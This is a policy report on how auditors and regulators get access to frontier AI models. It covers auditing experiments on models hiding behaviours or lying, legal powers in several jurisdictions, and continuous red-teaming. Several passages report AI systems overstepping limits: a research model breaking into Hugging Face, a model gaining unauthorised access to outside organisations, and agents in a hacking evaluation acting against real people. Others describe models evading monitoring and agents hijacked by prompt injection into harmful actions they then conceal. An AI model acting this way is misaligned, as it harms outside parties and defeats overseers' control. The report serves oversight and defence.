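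The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write varied pieces of raw text for the test model to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models that had been through the tougher training against confession, the rate was nearly four percentage points lower than with chat alone.

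One hidden behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. On one model with this bias, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs using only chat. It succeeded eight times when it could also see the model's internal features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy, and 15 times with prefilling, where a second AI model wrote the openings of the tested model's replies.

These results reflect the quality of the tools as much as the level of access. The internal readings were long and noisy, and the investigator often chased false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A stronger investigator might do better. No tool helped much on the hardest models, where the best improvement over chat was 2.1 points. The investigator also could not search the training data, which had been very useful in the auditing game. The case for access to records about a model may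 therefore be stronger than the case for access to its internals.

### What one hidden layer is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho's November 2026 study is the most direct attempt so far to measure what access is worth compared with queries and computing power. They simulated an auditor by training a probe to carry out each audit. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and the probe's size, which represented computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks.

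The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Increasing the size of the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but full access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because a fairness gap is defined by the model's outputs and can be estimated from enough of them.

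The second task involved a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries per model. They scored the probe by how often it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe was also given the model's confidence in its prediction, by 0.06 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the one nearest the input. The middle layer added almost nothing, and going beyond about 100 queries helped little.

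The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probe classified whether a model's reply was a lie, after training on 100 to 3,000 transcripts in which the model was instructed either to tell the truth or to deceive. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

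Goyal and colleagues present the trade-offs as level curves. Like a contour line on a map, a level curve joins all the combinations of resources that produce the same score. The average scores for lie detection show how to read one:

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Suppose an auditor needs a score of 0.90. The company can supply 3,000 transcripts and keep its hidden layers private, or it can reveal one layer and supply 100 transcripts, perhaps fewer. Both options give about the same score, so revealing one layer reduces the number of transcripts needed by a factor of about 30. If the auditor needs 0.95, transcripts alone are usually not enough within the range tested, and the company would have to reveal a layer.

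The trade-off between transcripts and access to a model's layers varies from model to model. Given only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The probes also did worse on types of lie they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. On one type, in which a model under pressure gives an answer it otherwise wouldn't, they did no better than guessing for two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made this slightly worse, probably because the probes were learning the details of one kind of lie.

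These audits were small and simulated, so writing the exchange rate into law would be a mistake. Two of the tasks used toy classifiers. In all three, the probe learned from examples with known answers, such as replies already marked as lies, which a real auditor often won't have. Better methods might also get more from the same resources, and the study did not test access to fine-tuning, training data or full weights. Two broader findings are more likely to hold up. The value of access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out, and the first look inside a language model may provide most of the benefit.

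An examiner can also save queries by making the developer do more of the work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer runs many tests to support a statistical claim and the auditor checks far fewer. The auditor must be able to run the program that generates the test cases. The auditor's workload for catching an error of size g grows in proportion to 1/g, compared with 1/g² for ordinary random sampling. For an error of one percentage point, that means roughly 100 checks instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

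### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' proposal of January 2026 combines access, time and company records into four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion:

| Level | Time | Main access | Can find | Can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, word probabilities, written reasoning, filters on or off, some company information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
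| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, incident records, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
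| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 would be practical by mid-2026, but that even with prompt investment, level 3 might not be practical until early 2027 and level 4 until late 2027. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

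An auditor at level 1 relies mostly on what the company says and can conclude little about systems outside the audit. An auditor at level 2 would rerun some of the company's own tests, which addresses the worry that developers report only their best results. Level 3 is the first to cover every model by default, including unreleased research models like the one behind the Hugging Face incident. Many of the tests before recent releases fall short even of level 1, because they lasted three working days and a level 1 audit takes a few weeks.

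Each step of this ladder up to level 3 adds a deeper view of the model, but AuditBench found that such views sometimes made an investigator perform worse. However, much of the extra confidence at levels 2 and 3 would come from logs, interviews, repeated tests and time, and the experiments do not count against those.

### Which questions need deep access

An examiner can use outputs alone to answer questions about how a released product behaves, such as how often it gives dangerous help, whether it treats groups differently, or whether it has refused less often since an update. The examiner must be able to run many queries and needs some assurance that the company is supplying the same system its customers use.

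To find out the worst a model could do, an examiner needs a version without safeguards and enough computing power to test it intensively. The examiner can usually work from outputs here too. Fine-tuning matters when the concern is that someone will steal the weights or retrain the model, or that the model is performing below its real ability.

Examiners have the strongest case for access to a model's internals when they have reason to distrust its answers, because the model may be lying or the developer may have swapped its responses. Even then, access to one hidden layer may be enough to detect familiar kinds of lie. Examiners looking for a hidden objective should ask for the training data as well as the internals. None of the experiments shows that examiners also need to take away a copy of the weights, the form of access that worries developers most on security grounds.

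Examiners need earlier checkpoints and training records to find out where a behaviour came from. Goyal and colleagues point out that the three METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident over six days could not query the main model involved. METR also warns that models may be learning to evade a developer's monitoring instead of learning to behave. It says an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether this is happening, because the examiner would need deep access to the company's internal systems. An examiner checking whether a company followed its own release procedure needs decision records and interviews, and may not need access to the model at all.

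Deep access also takes time to use. The AuditBench researchers had to build and test several stages of filtering before their investigator could make sense of the internal readings. A regulator who had to choose would probably do better with four weeks of access to the training records and a version of the model without safeguards than with three days of access to the weights.

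## What access the law gives regulators

Under European Union law, a regulator could probably demand four weeks with a developer's training records and a version of the model without safeguards. But by late November 2026, the only AI Act power the European Commission had publicly used against a developer was its power to request information. In the United States, Britain and Australia, a regulator would need the developer's consent for the same access.

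| Where | Who asks | For what | When | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | The AI Office | Documents, then the model, including its weights and source code | Whenever there is a legal ground; each request has its own purpose and deadline | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Models with advanced hacking ability | For up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get the model | No penalty in the order |
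| United States, testing agreements | The Commerce Department's AI centre | Major new models | Before and after release | No penalty |
| California, New York, Illinois | State officials; independent auditors in Illinois | Mainly documents | On set dates and after incidents; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation of California's or New York's duties |
| United Kingdom, Australia | Each country's AI institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | By agreement | No penalty |
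| China | The internet regulator and other agencies | Training data, algorithms and technical help, for public services | Before launch and at later inspections | Warnings, then suspension of the service |

### From documents to recall in the EU

Suppose a developer retrained a model in August, and the AI Office suspects that it now refuses fewer dangerous biology requests. The Office would normally begin with Article 91 of the AI Act, which, in the European Commission's current text, lets the Commission request the technical documentation the developer must already keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. At this stage, officials can choose the questions but still rely on the developer's written account.

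Article 92 lets the AI Office access the model itself, but the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can use this power only if the information gathered under Article 91 was not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the Union, from one of the most advanced models. An investigation of systemic risk would typically follow an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It does not require a failed request for documents, so officials who fear a serious danger can go straight to testing.

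Article 92 mentions programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", a phrase that could be read broadly or narrowly. The Commission settled what it covers in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Commission officials can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can set a minimum speed and volume for this access, which would help with tests that need tens of thousands of answers.

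The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off logs that would record what the examiners do. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

On paper, these provisions give regulators white-box access, much deeper than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of them mentions entering offices or interviewing staff, so an examiner who wanted to know why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert would probably have to ask in writing.

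Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A worrying document would not be enough for such an order, so the power to test matters for enforcement as well as for information. The July regulation lets the Commission act faster in an emergency. If there is preliminary evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market.

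Under Article 101, a company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing documents or access, but the current text of Article 101 applies the 3% limit to both.

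### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides a second kind of outside testing. Companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

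After release, signatories are also supposed to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The access experiments suggest an examiner needs roughly this level of access for most questions. But the company picks the evaluators and can turn applicants down.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Christoph, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, while Meta had not. The Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

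### The first requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers remain the preferred first step, and the formal powers are for cases where those talks fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

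The Commission first used the powers in the last week of August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about how they protect their models from theft, how they monitor their use, and how much access they give outside evaluators. She did not name the companies. A developer that ignores such a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.

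The Commission toughened its language in September. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling developers to "get their house in order" and mentioning model recalls as a last resort. On 9 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control.

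Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies over the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing the Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

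That finding alone does not allow the AI Office to test a model for compliance. Article 92 requires the information gathered under Article 91 to be insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers are not gathered under Article 91. The AI Office can then make a formal request under that article, and if the answers are also inadequate, it has its first ground for demanding access to the model.

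In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had changed since, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

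### Why the Commission has relied on offers

Before August, the Commission could not require companies to give it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had not led to access. Anthropic did offer the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen said at the time that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Commission's powers took effect.

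Since August the Commission has had the power to require access to models, but accepting a developer's offer of access is still quicker because officials don't have to establish a ground, consult the Board or issue a formal decision. The Commission also has few people to do the testing, and some of the models it most wants to see may fall outside the Act.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that happen before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The research model behind the Hugging Face incident would be a clear example.

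In reply, the Commission can reasonably point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. Article 2 also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as something a developer does deliberately to gather data, which poorly describes an accidental escape.

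If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could demand the weights of the model behind ChatGPT but not those of the research model that broke into Hugging Face. It could still ask OpenAI what the incident implies for the products the company sells in Europe, and the November questions about changes to safety practices seem to be an attempt to do so.

### Britain, China and Australia

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so its access depends on each company's goodwill, which can change from one version of a model to the next. At times it has still had better access than the Commission. According to The Decoder, it was able to test Mythos Preview directly while the Commission was still negotiating. In September, however, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release.

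China's regulators have compulsory powers. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, developers must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering services that could influence public opinion. Article 19 lets the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and other agencies inspect the services afterwards. During an inspection, developers must explain their training data and algorithms and provide technical help. If a developer breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, the authorities can suspend the service.

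A Chinese technical standard from 2024 also sets pass marks. A model should refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it ought to refuse. This resembles the biology test in the earlier example, though much of the Chinese testing concerns political content. The *Interim Measures* do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, which leaves a gap much like Europe's.

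In its *National AI Plan* of December 2025, Australia chose to rely on existing laws rather than pass a general AI law. It also chose to set up an AI Safety Institute, which tests models but has no power to demand access to them.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. Its third section sets up access to new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to prepare two things.

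The first is a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how good a model is at hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

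Officials therefore get at most 30 days with the model, and that period ends before the first outside companies get it, possibly well before the public does. The order does not specify what officials should do in that time. Just Security infers from press coverage that they would look for vulnerabilities and deal with them before release. The order also does not provide for officials to examine the model again after an update.

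The secrecy also creates problems for developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria, even though the public can usually comment on a federal standard. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when a review applies to them.

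Section 3(c) of the order does not allow section 3 to be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This restriction applies only to section 3 and does not take away powers the government has under other laws. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who felt forced to seek approval could not sue on the basis of section 3(c) alone.

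### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it private. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in it is meant to restrict open models after their release, and that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a lot to the British institute.

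The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. But companies that do take part may face closer questions about their training data, their models' design and their red-teaming results. The answers could be more useful to an examiner than the 30 days with the model.

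Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, cites two cases from the summer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration approved the release in July.

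This is convincing evidence that the government can delay a release when it wants to, but not that officials have a right to examine anything. A company that has watched a rival lose its product has a strong reason to give officials access, but officials relying on that pressure have no published rules about what they may see, for how long, or what they owe the company in return. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to require disclosure and allow judicial review when the government restricts a model.

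The National Institute of Standards and Technology's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are broader. The agency was to receive major new models before and after release, and the agreements covered more than hacking. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not require anyone to publish the test results. Developers entered all of the agreements voluntarily, so the government cannot penalize a developer that stops cooperating.

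### State laws

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use outside assessors, and to disclose in their reports on new models how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can subpoena records in an investigation, but officials have no routine right to test a model.

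New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight. The department already sends examiners into banks and insurers, but under the RAISE Act its staff will mainly read frameworks and incident reports.

Illinois goes further with Senate Bill 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the only one of the three laws that requires such audits even when nothing has gone wrong. But an auditor could check much of a company's compliance from its records, so how much the audits contribute to dynamic access will depend on whether auditors also test models. An annual audit could also easily miss an episode as short as OpenAI's.

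Federal policy could weaken all three laws. In December 2025, as Ropes & Gray recounts, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard.

### Proposals in Washington

The Center for American Progress cites two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to govern frontier models. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. Another bill, H.R. 6356, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

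Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding regime in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This would fill the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because evaluators inside a company could see a research model during training. The waiting period would give them time to test the model before it changed anything else. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic could afford such a regime more easily than a small competitor could. The access would be no less useful for that, but it is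 a reason to look carefully at whom the rules would cover.

### What the US Constitution allows

A federal law like this would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical company refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court agreed with the company. But the Court made such a warrant fairly easy to get, because the inspector needs only a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect, not evidence of a violation.

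Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, inspectors don't need a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits their timing and scope enough to substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had put only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels. The government would find it hard to argue that frontier AI belongs in the category, because the industry had almost no rules of its own in America before 2026.

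Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by letting a developer take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it has to comply, which *Patel* generally requires for inspections of this kind. A planned evaluation could easily wait a few weeks while the objections are argued. Officials would need a warrant in advance for a surprise inspection, because the delay would remove the surprise. Running tests on a public chatbot probably is not a search, since officials would see only what any customer sees.

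The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it had promised to keep. A law that let officials examine model weights but not disclose them would therefore be much safer legally than one that required publication.

Requiring developers to produce documents also raises a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are most likely to uphold a requirement that a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products. In two decisions in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of California laws that required online companies to report on contested matters, such as how they define hate speech or what risks their services pose to children. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is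 also a contested opinion. The state could reply that it is asking about the dangers of a product, not about anyone's views on speech.

Nobody knows how the courts would decide, but the argument affects whether a law should require documents or access. A law that lets an examiner run tests requires the company to express fewer opinions than a law that makes it write a risk assessment. But testing intrudes further into the company's property, so a law that allows it needs better procedures.

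### A right to come back

In February, when engineers were already using the hypothetical model inside the company, the AI Office's power over it would be in dispute and China's *Interim Measures* would not apply. California would receive a quarterly summary. American agencies could see the model under Executive Order 14409 if it was good enough at hacking and the developer chose to bring it to them.

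The 30-day period under the order would be over by the public release in April. Connecting the model to a web browser in June, retraining it in August and patching its filter in October would not start another period unless the unpublished framework adds one. An agreement with the Commerce Department's centre could cover all three changes as long as the developer kept cooperating. Chinese inspectors could return after each change if the company offered the model to the public in China.

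The AI Office could also request access again, although Article 92 provides for separate requests, each with its own purpose and deadline. The July regulation comes closer to continuous oversight by allowing the Commission to receive information in real time or close to it, for a period the Commission sets. That provision covers how information is sent, so the Commission would still need a ground under Article 91 or 92 to demand it. The Commission could try to define the purpose of one request broadly enough to cover a year of updates. Otherwise it would have to make a new request after each one, and Article 92 does not limit the number of requests.

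## Continuous red-teaming

An examiner who returns after an update needs to tell whether the model has become easier or harder to misuse. The main method available is continuous red-teaming, in which testers keep attacking the model for as long as it is in use, rechecking fixes and adding new attacks.

Continuous red-teaming differs from more familiar kinds of testing. With a benchmark, testers ask every model the same questions, like the 500 biology requests in the earlier example. The scores are easy to compare, but a developer can prepare for the questions, whereas a red-teamer changes them in response to the model's answers. A single red-teaming exercise before release may involve the same people and methods, but nobody returns to check whether the fixes worked or a later update undid them.

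In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. They choose what to test within the company's rules, so a month without reports may only mean that nobody tried. In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into an organisation's computers, usually for a set period and within an agreed scope. A red team testing an AI model may instead look for a harmful answer that the model would give to any paying customer.

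### From choosing a threat to keeping the case

A cycle starts by defining a threat, including who the attacker is, what they want from the model, and what would count as success. This choice can decide the result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which attacks that people put directly to an AI agent succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, while attacks planted in outside material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at UK AISI needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. A regulator who asked only about biological misuse would have greatly overestimated the safeguards against other harmful content.

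The testers then search for failures, by hand and with software. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a study for the research group FAR.AI, compared the two approaches in a search for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and it counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Software assembled 1,000 candidate techniques at random from a library of 67 building blocks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

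| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert and the random search did best in the same fields, which suggests that cheap automated testing can find where a model is weak, and that people are more useful for measuring how weak it is. Both searches used the same library, so neither could have found a weakness outside it.

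Automated testing carries risks of its own. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

When red-teamers find a failure, someone has to judge how serious it is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It goes from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

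Anthropic illustrates the severity scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Severity can therefore fall without any change to the model, and an examiner can't judge it without knowing what other tools can do. Developers benefit from low scores, so the examiner should score jailbreaks independently.

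Testers normally report a serious failure privately, because publishing it before there is a fix would help attackers. The developer can then block the particular technique or repair the weakness behind it, which is usually better but slower. The testers then retest with the original attack, variations on it, and harmless requests that resemble it, since a filter can easily block legitimate requests along with the attack.

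Finally, the testers save the attack and run it against later versions. Developers patch the attacks they know about, so a saved attack gradually becomes less useful for measuring how well a model resists attack, but it can still reveal when an update has undone an old fix.

### When to start again

UK AISI has suggested several occasions for retesting, such as when a model gains a new tool. A change to the safeguards should also start a new cycle of red-teaming. In the weeks after Fable 5's release, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter to let through more harmless research. That was a reasonable improvement for customers, but loosening a filter could also reopen a route that testers had closed.

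Red-teaming results can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers' abilities change. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so every earlier clean result for those systems had to be rechecked. A regulator is likely to miss some developments like this, which is a good reason to also run red-teaming cycles on a fixed schedule.

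### What a government did with a finding

In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 in response to a red-teaming result, three days after the model's release. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Miami Herald (2026), they took the finding to the department rather than directly to Anthropic, even though Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor.

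Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The US testing centre, then called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

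Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the finding down. But if its account is right, the government took a product away from users worldwide over a failure that gave attackers almost nothing new. The episode supports Anthropic's complaint that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

With an agreed severity scale, a regulator could match its response to the finding. It might log a minor failure and check it in the next cycle, set a deadline for fixing a moderate one, and restrict the product only if the failure is severe and the developer can't contain it quickly. In the EU, a failure found during the AI Office's own evaluation could also justify an order to reduce a systemic risk.

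Anthropic has since promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that a letter from the Commerce Secretary records a similar agreement to find and fix security risks. These promises cover much of the red-teaming cycle, but they apply to only one government and depend on the company keeping them.

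### What success rates and expert hours hide

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. Contestants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was doing a job such as sorting email, and the contestant controlled one piece of the material it read. To succeed, the contestant had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, not reveal it in its final message.

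The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably harder to hijack.

About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. But contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded. Both figures are correct, so a company could quote the first and a critic the second, which is four times as high.

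A low success rate per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can do. At 0.5%, someone making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries. In the 2025 contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. Yet when researchers selected strong attacks from the contest and allowed ten tries, they got most models to commit nearly every violation they tested.

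The rate depends on the contestants as well as the models. A few skilled people had an outsized influence on the 2026 results. The rules also helped attackers, who could read the whole conversation before choosing their words. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Comparing models within the contest is therefore more reliable than comparing its rates with those from another contest or from real use.

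Expert hours to the first serious failure are a more useful measure for a defender, because they show how much skilled work an attack takes. The best-known figures come from UK AISI's latest *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed a new technique and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

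That's a large difference, but it comes from two unnamed systems in one of the most heavily defended fields. UK AISI found much less progress in other fields and at some other developers. The measured time also covers only the discovery of the technique. A novice would probably need far longer than seven hours to invent it, but could copy it in minutes if the expert posted it online.

FAR.AI's dollar figures have a similar limitation, because FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its tools. Its counts of universal jailbreaks also depend on the success rate it requires, since a technique that works on 74% of requests is not counted.

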